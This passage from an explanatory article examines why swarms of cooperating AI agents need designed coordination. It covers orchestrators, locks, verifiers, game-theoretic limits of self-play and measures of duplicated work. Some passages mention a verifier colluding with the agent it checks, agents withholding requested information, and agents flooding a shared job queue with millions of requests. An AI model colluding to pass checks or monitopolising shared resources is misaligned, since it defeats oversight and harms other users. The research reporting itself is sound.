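# Why swarms of cooperating AI agents need designed coordination

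## What an agent swarm is and what the argument claims

An agent swarm is a large group of AI agents that work at the same time on a single goal and can affect or inform one another. Software companies use swarms to write programs, search for security flaws, gather information and prove theorems. Some researchers argue that capable agents and a shared goal are not enough for a swarm to divide its work well or settle on a good answer. They say someone has to build in the coordination, either by writing rules for the group or by training the models to work together. Others expect capable models to organise themselves.

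### Agents, and why developers use many of them

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model produces text, some of which calls a tool such as a web search, and it continues once the result comes back as more text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used much the same definition in a June 2025 engineering post that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. Everything the model has read and written during a task sits in its context window, its working memory, which has a fixed size. Developers measure the window in tokens, units of text that are each a short word or part of a longer one. The window in Anthropic's research system held 200,000 tokens. Developers usually measure computing effort in tokens too.

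Developers use several agents for speed, separate working memories and more total computation. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, however, a team often takes longer overall than a single agent, because it typically uses three to ten times as many tokens for an equivalent task. Anthropic's June 2025 post reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, but this is relative to the same system taking its steps in series. Anthropic names thoroughness as the main benefit of using several agents.

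Lin, writing for the AI code editor company Cursor in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suspects that separate memories contribute more than parallel work to a swarm's ability to scale. A single agent on a long job has to hold both the overall plan and the detail of the current step, and each crowds out the other. In a swarm, one agent can plan without reading the detail, and another can use its whole context window for one narrow piece.

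The effect of extra computation is hard to separate from the effect of teamwork. According to the June 2025 post, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, a newsletter account of the same system, strongly links the improvement to token use. A single agent with the larger token budget might therefore have achieved some of the same gain.

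### One small task, several arrangements

Suppose somebody wants a list of the directors of ten companies and the names of any who sit on more than one of the boards. One agent working down the list repeats nothing, and it can spot the shared directors as long as the first board is still in its context window when it reaches the tenth. Anthropic tried its research system on a bigger version of the first part, listing the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

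The simplest way to add agents is to run independent copies that never communicate. If ten copies each receive the whole task, they do the same work ten times. Comparing their answers can catch some errors, but fewer than with ten human researchers, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of a coding project exactly the same name. If each copy instead receives a different company, no work is repeated, but a person has to divide the task in advance, and no agent sees two boards, so the shared directors go unnoticed.

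An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Here it could write ten assignments and look for repeated names itself. The results depend heavily on how well it writes the assignments. Anthropic's June 2025 post, as Willison quotes it, specifies that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also describes early agents that started 50 subagents for a simple query. Information can also be lost between the subagents and the orchestrator. Suppose the subagent on company three learns that a director left last month for company seven. The subagent on company seven, which is reading an old annual report, needs that fact, but will get it only if the first subagent includes it in its summary and the orchestrator sees the connection. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*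 (2026) warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. An orchestrator that reads only summaries has no easy way to tell that one of its ten lists is out of date.

Peer agents have no fixed hierarchy. They share a forum, a document or a code repository (a store that holds a project's files and their history), and each decides what to do next. News of the departing director now reaches every agent that reads the forum, but it is less clear which agent should do what. Two agents may both start with the best-known company, while the ninth gets no attention because each agent leaves it to the others. Developers often use locks to deal with this. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, each of the sixteen agents claimed a task by writing a small text file, and an agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick a different one.

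A lock stops two agents from working on company four at the same time, but it doesn't ensure that any agent takes up the question about shared directors, which belongs to no single company. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a similar gap in a much larger project, where agents of equal status avoided the difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Such agents may also keep replying to each other about a finding, using up tokens without making progress, so Anthropic recommends a time budget or an agent whose job is to decide when the answer is good enough.

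None of these arrangements checks the lists by itself. Developers can add a verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects the work of the others. Anthropic's guide warns that a verifier with no criterion beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives. For the ten companies, the criterion might be that every name appears on the company's own website, with the date of the page.

### The argument

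The case for designed coordination has four steps:

1. Agents that share a goal still have to settle who does what.
2. The shared goal does not settle it, because many different divisions of the work would serve the goal equally well.
3. Skill at the individual tasks does not settle it either.
4. So somebody has to design the coordination.

The argument here concerns miscoordination, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. The paper distinguishes it from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting that people want to be competitive. Two agents that both research company four have miscoordinated. If one agent is told to finish cheaply and another to leave nothing out, and they undo each other's work over a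 paid database, they are in conflict. If a verifier and the agent it is supposed to challenge agree to let everything pass, they are colluding. Conflict and collusion can also occur in a swarm with one overall goal if the orchestrator hands out incompatible sub-goals or each agent has its own score.

The first premise needs little defence, but some work already consists of separate tasks, such as scanning a thousand unrelated programs for flaws. The argument has little force for such work.

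Simple arithmetic supports the second. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten agents to ten companies, one to one, all equally good for the task. If the agents cannot communicate and each picks a company at random, each company has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not being picked, so the group covers six or seven of the ten on average. If the agents all reason alike and pick the same company, the group covers only one.

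Communication makes this much easier. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with identical preferences can coordinate if one announces its intended action and the rest follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. One forum post assigning the ten companies would be enough. The agents would still need a common way to decide whose post to follow, and they would have to keep to it. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, found that agents that had shared their plans still had trouble keeping their commitments and predicting what their partners would do.

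Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a two-agent game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also quit, for a point or less. The light would work perfectly if both players took "on" to mean cat, or both took it to mean dog, but they cannot agree on a convention beforehand. If Bob is equally likely to hold either one, signalling with the light earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5.

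In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Each treated its own convention as the natural one. Greater capability did not reliably help: the small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did not. Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise switched on the light whatever the animal was. This is worrying for swarms made of copies of one model, although the players in this game, unlike most agents in a swarm, could not exchange messages.

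In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, needed pieces from one another to complete their tasks, and could exchange messages without penalty. They were told to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple policy (ask for what you lack, send what others ask for, submit when ready) completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with output (r = 0.16). When software answered every request automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so most of its shortfall came from agents that did not send what others had asked for. The sample is small and now dated, with only eight models from 2025. Each agent also had a private payoff that counted only the tasks it submitted, so this is not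 a pure test of miscoordination.

After experiments with its own models, Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". But the same experiments also gave some evidence that newer models coordinate better. When swarms of Claude agents built a computer game together, the older models abandoned many changes that clashed, and somewhat newer ones avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files. The most recent, Sonnet 5, shared code and still got most of its changes into the final program. Hammond and colleagues also think it is reasonable to expect less miscoordination as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which better models may make worse. The third premise is therefore safest as the modest claim that more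 skill does not guarantee better coordination. The evidence so far is mixed on whether more skill usually improves it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because agents might work out their own conventions during a run. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and an identical prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, without anyone assigning the specialities. But people had supplied the forum, told the agents to review one another's findings, and appointed a separate agent as arbiter, so it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to the agents.

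### Two meanings of "designed"

People can design coordination by writing down roles, locks, shared task lists and rules for review. Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind. They gave both agents the same short text of general coordination principles, and the agents then consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. Developers can also design coordination through training. They reward a model for what the group achieves, perhaps with a deduction for the time or tokens it uses, and the model learns to divide work without anybody specifying how. Anthropic ends its August 2026 report by asking for both kinds of design, through environments that put agents under social pressure and computing systems rebuilt for agents.

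The remedies that Yadav and colleagues tried divide in roughly the same way. Telling models explicitly when to ask, send and submit about doubled the output of those that had been executing the task badly. Models that had been withholding information responded to a small bonus for sharing it. The bonus is more like a training objective than a rule, although Yadav and colleagues changed only the payoffs and did not retrain the models.

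A critic can consistently argue that people should stop drawing organisation charts for agents and train them to cooperate instead. The criticism of written structure has some support. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, prompts that prescribed teams or named one agent as chief executive made little difference, and Lin removed an "integrator" role because it had created more bottlenecks than it solved. However, Lin still keeps planners and workers apart, and puts the right amount of structure "somewhere in the middle".

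The opposing view is that neither kind of design is necessary, because training for general capability will also produce coordination. The strongest case for this view is the run of about 10,000 concurrent agents in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The two views conflict only if "trained" means trained on an objective that deliberately rewards coordination. If any training counted as design, every well-coordinated swarm would support the argument and no result could count against it.

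## Game theory: why guarantees for competing agents do not carry over to cooperating ones

Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and poker through self-play, in which an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. Part of its appeal comes from a theorem that covers only two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses. Developers could try to teach language models teamwork in a similar way, by giving the copies a shared score, but the theorem would not apply. A swarm with one goal is closer to a common-payoff game, where all the players receive the same reward, and the known guarantees for such games are much weaker.

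### What two opponents can count on

Game theorists describe a small zero-sum game with a table of numbers, A. Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and Bob pays Alice the number where they cross. Both may randomise, so Alice's strategy is a list x of probabilities for the rows, and Bob's is a list y of probabilities for the columns. Alice's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries weighted by how likely each is to come up.

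In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce a move in advance will lose. But a player who announces only the probabilities, a third for each move, loses nothing on average, as Roughgarden (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann was the first to prove, extends this to every two-player zero-sum game:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

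On the left, Alice commits to her probabilities first and Bob replies with whatever hurts her most. On the right, Bob commits first. Both sides equal the same number, called the value of the game. Alice therefore has a strategy that earns her at least this value on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that keeps her average from exceeding it. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, and let u(x, y) be Alice's expected payoff when she plays x and Bob plays y. Alice does not gain by switching from x₁ to x₂ while Bob plays y₁, so u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁). Bob, who wants u to be small, does not gain by switching from y₂ to y₁ while Alice plays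 x₂, so u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂). Together these give u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂). Swapping the labels gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) includes a proof that (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are equilibria too. Alice and Bob can therefore train separately, against different opponents, and if each learns an equilibrium strategy, the two strategies will form an equilibrium.

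Players can also find these strategies by repeated play, without solving the table. A player's regret is how much more per round the best single action would have earned over all the rounds so far than the player actually earned. Some simple learning rules drive regret towards zero against any opponent. One such rule, exponential weights, gives every action a weight and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is what that action would have earned and η sets the speed of learning. With n actions, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(log n / T).

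Now suppose Alice and Bob each have regret of at most ε/2 after T rounds. Let w be Alice's average payoff, and let x̂ and ŷ be Alice's and Bob's average strategies. Because Alice's regret is low, no row would have earned her more than w + ε/2 against ŷ. Because Bob's is low, no column would have held her below w − ε/2 against x̂. So if both play their average strategies, Alice earns at least w − ε/2 and could earn at most w + ε/2 by switching, a gain of at most ε. The same is true for Bob. As the rounds go on, ε shrinks to zero and the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

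The result is about the players' average strategies, and their latest strategies may never settle. If two rock-paper-scissors players always choose the move that beats the other's last one, they will cycle through the moves forever, even though each plays every move a third of the time. Researchers still make this distinction. For example, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) measures the convergence of the average, best and last strategies separately.

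### Partners can settle on a poor answer

The proof fails when the players share a payoff, because Alice's and Bob's low regret now both show only that the pair did at least about as well as it would have done if one of them had stuck to a single action. Neither gives a lower bound on what their average strategies would earn. Suppose two agents succeed only if they choose the same one of two doors, and they switch between left and right together. They succeed every time, but their average strategies are each 50% left and 50% right, and two agents who followed those strategies independently would succeed only half the time.

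Step-by-step improvement works better when agents share a payoff than when their payoffs are opposed. Whenever one agent switches to an action with a higher payoff, the payoff rises for both. The number of action combinations is finite, so the switching must eventually stop, and it stops at an equilibrium. But that equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates the problem with the climbing game. Two agents choose at the same time, one picking a row of a payoff table and the other a column, and both receive the number in the cell where they cross.

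| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Row 1 and column 1 might each stand for an agent rewriting its half of a program for a new interface. The result is best if both agents do this, but the program breaks if one does it while the other repairs the old interface.

At the start of training, each agent faces a partner that chooses actions more or less at random. Row 1 then earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, and row 2 earns about −5.7. Row 3 averages about 1.7 and never earns less than 0. The column agent's three actions average about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. So both agents move to their third action and receive 5.

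From there, suppose the agents take turns making their best reply to each other. Against column 3, the row agent can get 0, 6 or 5, so it moves to row 2. Against row 2, the column agent can get −30, 7 or 6, so it moves to column 2. Neither can now improve by moving alone, so they stay at 7. If the column agent goes first, it stays in column 3, and the same moves follow.

To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to action 1 together. If the partner plays action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, switching has an expected payoff of 41p − 30 and staying has one of 7 − 37p, so switching is better only if p is above about 47%. An agent whose partner has played action 2 for hundreds of rounds has no reason to believe p is anywhere near that high.

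Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents took this route, from 5 to 6 to 7. They learned by trial and error, exploring less over time, and Claus and Boutilier proved that such learners end up in some equilibrium. In another of their games, the best outcomes scored 10, a safe one scored 2, and the agents were penalized if they chose different ones of the two best options. As the penalty grew, the agents became less likely to find a 10. Letting each agent see what its partner had done helped surprisingly little.

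The same games show why it is difficult to credit one agent for a shared reward. Row 1 belongs to the best pair in the table, yet the row agent's own experience gives it a score of −6.3, because every reward also depends on the partner's experiments. Even in a matching game that gives a reward of 10 for agreement and 0 otherwise, each action looks worth 5 while the partner chooses at random, so the agent learns nothing about which to prefer. The problem gets worse with more agents. If ten agents each add an independent and equally variable amount to the team's score, each agent's contribution accounts for only a tenth of the variation in that score.

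Claus and Boutilier's remedy was to change how the agents explore. When agents favoured actions that could bring a high reward if the partner cooperated, while still considering what the partner was likely to do, they reached an optimal outcome every time in the penalty game. This coordination was designed into the learning rule and needed no roles or messages.

It is unclear how far the climbing game applies to language models. An agent that can read the table and send one message ("let's both play 1") can easily reach 11. Hayler and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog game several leading models failed, also found that language models reliably solved a different coordination puzzle on which two widely used multi-agent learning algorithms got stuck, because the models could reason directly about the rules instead of relying on trial and error. In most real work, however, nobody has the table,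 so agents learn what a combination of choices is worth by trying it, and a failed joint change to a large program can waste a lot of effort. Lin's account of agents of equal status that kept to small, safe changes fits this pattern, but other explanations would fit too.

### Partners can learn conventions that clash

Two opponents can play strategies from different equilibria without losing anything by it, but partners who do so often score worse. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both get a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, which scores 0.1 on average. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Guessing among the other nine scores about 0.11 on average, but the 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so two strangers who both reason this way can both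 choose it and score 0.9. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because they can settle on one of the better levers with their training partner and score 1.0 every time. When paired with an agent from a separate training run, they usually choose different levers and score nothing.

The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods and paired them with one another.

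| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair, an agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced, prevents many such codes from forming. Ordinary self-play maximises the pair's joint score, while Other-Play maximises their average score when the game's interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, are shuffled for one partner. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails during training, so the agents do not learn it.

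The improvement also held with human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

The drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is an extreme case. The twelve agents differed in network design as well as in their random starting points. The self-play agent in the human test scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in starting point. Still, different starting points alone can be enough to prevent agents from coordinating. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) ran self-play 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi, changing only the random starting point. Players from different runs learned different conventions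 and failed to coordinate with each other.

Copies of a single model can fail to coordinate too, as GPT-5.2 did in the cat-and-dog game. Hayler and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to write programs that could play every role in a small cooperative game. The programs did well when one played all the roles, but clearly worse when paired with a program the same model had written independently. In the cat-and-dog game, some programs matched "cat" with "light on" because each came first in its list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "light off".

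Unlike the Hanabi agents, these models also have language, and words can suggest the same convention to all of them. In one game the models independently matched A with 1 and C with 2 and scored almost perfectly, where older methods would have taken a safe, lower reward. But obvious cues can conflict. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest and another had a big red arrow on it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

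Hayler and colleagues found that written principles of coordination reduced failures in most of the games they tried with Grok 4.1 Fast, and in five of nine with GPT-5.2. But in games where the agents had time to work out a convention as they played, the principles made them too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option.

### Planning for a team is harder than planning for one agent

One response is to have a planner work out the best plan for the whole team beforehand and give each agent its part. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed how difficult this can be in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They considered a planner who knows everything about a task: its possible states, what each action does, what each agent will be able to see, and the rewards. The planner must write each agent a set of instructions that it can carry out using only its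 own observations.

A single agent that always sees the whole situation can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent has only a partial view, the problem is harder (PSPACE-complete). With two such agents it becomes NEXP-complete, at least when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, and no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on the unproven belief that P differs from NP.

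Planning for a team is difficult because each agent has to account for its partner's observations as well as its own. If an agent sees one of two signals after each step, a plan for ten decisions needs an action for each of 1,023 possible histories (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512). A lone agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities about the state of the world, but an agent in a team also has to consider what its partner may do next, which depends on what the partner has seen.

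In Bernstein and colleagues' proof, each of two agents learns a location in an enormous grid and has to name the tile that belongs there. Neither knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling, agreed beforehand. Determining whether the agents can succeed therefore means determining whether a valid tiling exists.

These results describe the worst case for finding the best possible plan, and a swarm needs only a good one. Two ways of making the problem easier are also familiar from practice. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), if agents can share everything they observe at no cost, planning for a team is only as hard as planning for one agent with a partial view. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' actions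 and observations do not affect one another and their observations together reveal the full state. If the agents also have a single shared goal and uniform costs, the problem can become as easy as planning for one agent with a full view.

So it helps to let agents talk and to divide the work into independent parts. Language-model agents can talk, but each message uses tokens and takes up space in the receiving agent's context window. If ten agents have each filled a window, none of them can hold what all ten have read.

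A computer can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum table in polynomial time. Finding the best cell of a common-payoff table is even easier, because it is the one with the largest number. Coordination is hard because the agents have separate information and the table of all their possible plans would be astronomically large, and sharing a goal neither causes nor removes this difficulty.

### The guarantee also fails for most competitors

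Competition alone does not secure the guarantee, which requires exactly two players as well as opposed payoffs. Roughgarden points out that adding a dummy player who receives the negative of the others' combined payoff turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Whatever can go wrong between two partners can therefore also go wrong in a three-player zero-sum game. In experiments for *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022), regret and the distance from equilibrium fell together when there were two players, but not when there were three or more.

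Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from each other. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but so is every rotation of it. If each player works out a different rotation, their stands may end up side by side. Facebook AI concludes that in a game with more than two players, a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

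The guarantee weakens gradually as the players' interests align. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) extends the theorem to two players whose payoffs sum to at most a small amount δ. Their average strategies approach a point where neither can gain more than 2δ by changing strategy. This bound is useful for near-opponents. But if two partners each receive the same reward of up to 1, their payoffs can sum to 2, and the resulting bound of 4 is worthless because it exceeds the reward itself. Many dealings fall between these cases, such as those of two sellers who would both profit from high prices.

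A method can work well without a guarantee. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped build the leading poker programs, gives an example in the slides for his thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are hard to compute and may not be worth playing, yet the algorithms used for those games also worked well in six-player poker. Pluribus, which cost under $150 to train, beat professionals over 10,000 hands in 2019.

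Brown is nevertheless one of the clearest critics of extending self-play to language models by analogy. Brown argued in an October 2025 lecture that people's intuitions about self-play are "basically overfit" to games like Go and chess, according to the notes *Lecture 06* (2025). In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explained that self-play between two opponents converges to the minimax strategy, which on average does not lose to any opponent. Players want such a strategy in Go and chess, but its value is debatable even in two-player poker, where a less defensive strategy would win more money from weak opponents. Outside two-player zero-sum games, Brown said, minimax is "actually not a useful policy anymore".

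In the same interview, however, Brown described many existing approaches to multi-agent AI as too heuristic and expected models to develop an understanding of other agents as they grow, rather than recommending that people design the coordination by hand. The mathematics removes one reason for confidence in self-play among partners, but it does not settle whether more capable models will coordinate well for other reasons.

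### An early test with language models

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested self-play without the guarantee. In their negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which each values differently, and then submit private proposals. If the proposals don't match, both get nothing. Player 1's reward was X + λY, where X is the player's own score and Y the partner's. The game was fully cooperative when λ was 1, had the usual mix of motives when λ was 0, and was zero-sum when λ was −1.

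In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and Liao and colleagues then trained the model further on the dialogues with above-average scores. After up to ten rounds, the average score had risen from 0.4 to 5.8 in the mixed version, where the highest possible average was 7.5, and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version, where it was 15. Scores with human partners also rose, from 0.8 to 4.9 in the mixed version and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative version.

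These ratios are large mainly because the initial scores were so low. Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8% of games, and it often broke the rules or invented items. After training, it agreed in 96.4% of mixed games and 91.0% of cooperative ones. Liao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this higher agreement rate, and found little sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics or high-level strategy. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 with no training. When they trained GPT-3.5 on sample games first, self-play added only a little.

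The zero-sum version had the worst results, even though theory is most favourable there. The model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to regret-minimising rules in the limit of many rounds, whereas the model imitated above-average games for only ten rounds. Whether a game has a guarantee can therefore be a poor guide to what a short training run will achieve.

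The cooperative results also show a milder version of the Hanabi problem. After training, 89.6% of the model's cooperative games with itself ended in a division that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with 38.0% of its games with human partners. Part of the gap arose because self-play in the cooperative version had made the model's messages considerably longer, and people did not always read them to the end.

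## How duplicated and useless work is measured

Some duplication in a swarm comes from chance alone, as with the ten agents that picked companies at random. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally useful tasks at random, each task has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not being picked. On average, the agents therefore cover about 63 tasks, and the other 37 picks are repeats.

For n agents and m tasks:

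expected tasks covered = m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

expected repeats = n − m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

If the swarm and the task list grow together, the share of tasks covered settles at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Adding agents to the same list raises coverage, but most of the extra agents repeat tasks that others cover. With 300 agents, the group would cover about 95 of the 100 tasks and make about 205 repeats.

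### Similar agents repeat more

These figures apply when each agent is equally likely to pick any task. If each agent picks task i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of tasks covered is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all tasks, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks seem like obvious starting points, and each agent has a 50% chance of picking one of those ten. The 100 agents then cover about 48 tasks instead of 63.

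Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In the experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name, the name was "mvp-game-loop". If the names had been tasks, the 30 agents would have covered at most 13, while 30 agents picking at random from 30 tasks would cover about 19. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model, so when these match, the agents act alike even with a huge range of options. Anthropic also asked a swarm whose agents could talk to each other to have each agent build something impressive. Over half still built ray tracers (programs that draw scenes by simulating light) or compilers, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

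Anthropic picked out these striking examples, so they don't show a typical rate of duplication. Two agents that use the same branch name may also write different code. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

Identical choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Even a small swarm could do this, since ten such programs could send that many requests in a little over two hours.

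However, the ratio overstates the wasted computation, because small programs sent the requests and each one used almost no tokens. The main harm was that the queue became nearly useless to everyone. A count of rejected requests is therefore a poor measure of how much of the agents' own effort was wasted, and researchers have proposed several other measures.

### Measures that compare a team with one agent

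*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, task set and arrangement. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Decentralized teams debate in rounds. Centralized teams have an orchestrator. Hybrid teams also have one, but their subagents can message each other.

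Let T be the average number of turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and let S be the share of tasks completed successfully. Three of the measures are then:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

efficiency = S_team / (T_team / T_single)

task-level error amplification = (1 − S_team) / (1 − S_single)

For a single agent, overhead is 0 and efficiency equals its success rate. Kim and colleagues also measured redundancy and a second kind of error amplification, which they call trace-level.

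| Arrangement | Turns | Overhead | Redundancy | Efficiency | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.50 | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.41 | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.46 | 0.074 | 5.1 |

Overhead here is measured in turns, so a centralized team's overhead of 285% means that it took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. That doesn't mean it used four times as many tokens, because turns can be short, and Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average.

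The figure of 17.2 for independent teams comes from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Going by the average success rates, their task-level error amplification was about 1.2, and for the other teams it was close to 1. Kim and colleagues give no formula for the trace-level measure. They also count no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents never interact, so it is hard to say what the 17.2 represents.

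Kim and colleagues define redundancy differently in two places in their paper. One definition is the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The other is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, which they calculate by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The two measures can easily differ. For example, two agents that write reports on different companies in the same format may have very similar outputs without repeating any work.

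A score of 0.50 on the similarity measure is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated outputs would be. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses a correction for the same problem in comparisons of neural networks' internal representations. Researchers shuffle the inputs so that the pairs no longer match, recompute the score, and count only the excess over the shuffled pairs' score. If agents on unrelated tasks scored 0.4, a team's 0.5 would reflect little real overlap.

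In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured speed instead. They tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems and recorded when each subagent was running. For each stretch of time k with at least one subagent running, let nₖ be the number of subagents running and Δtₖ the length of the stretch.

parallelism rate = Σ nₖΔtₖ / Σ Δtₖ

parallelism gain = (total time of all model calls + total time of all tool calls) / actual time from start to finish

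The rate is the average number of subagents running at once. The gain is meant to measure how much time the overlap saved. A high rate did not guarantee a high gain. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate.

### The measures on one small run

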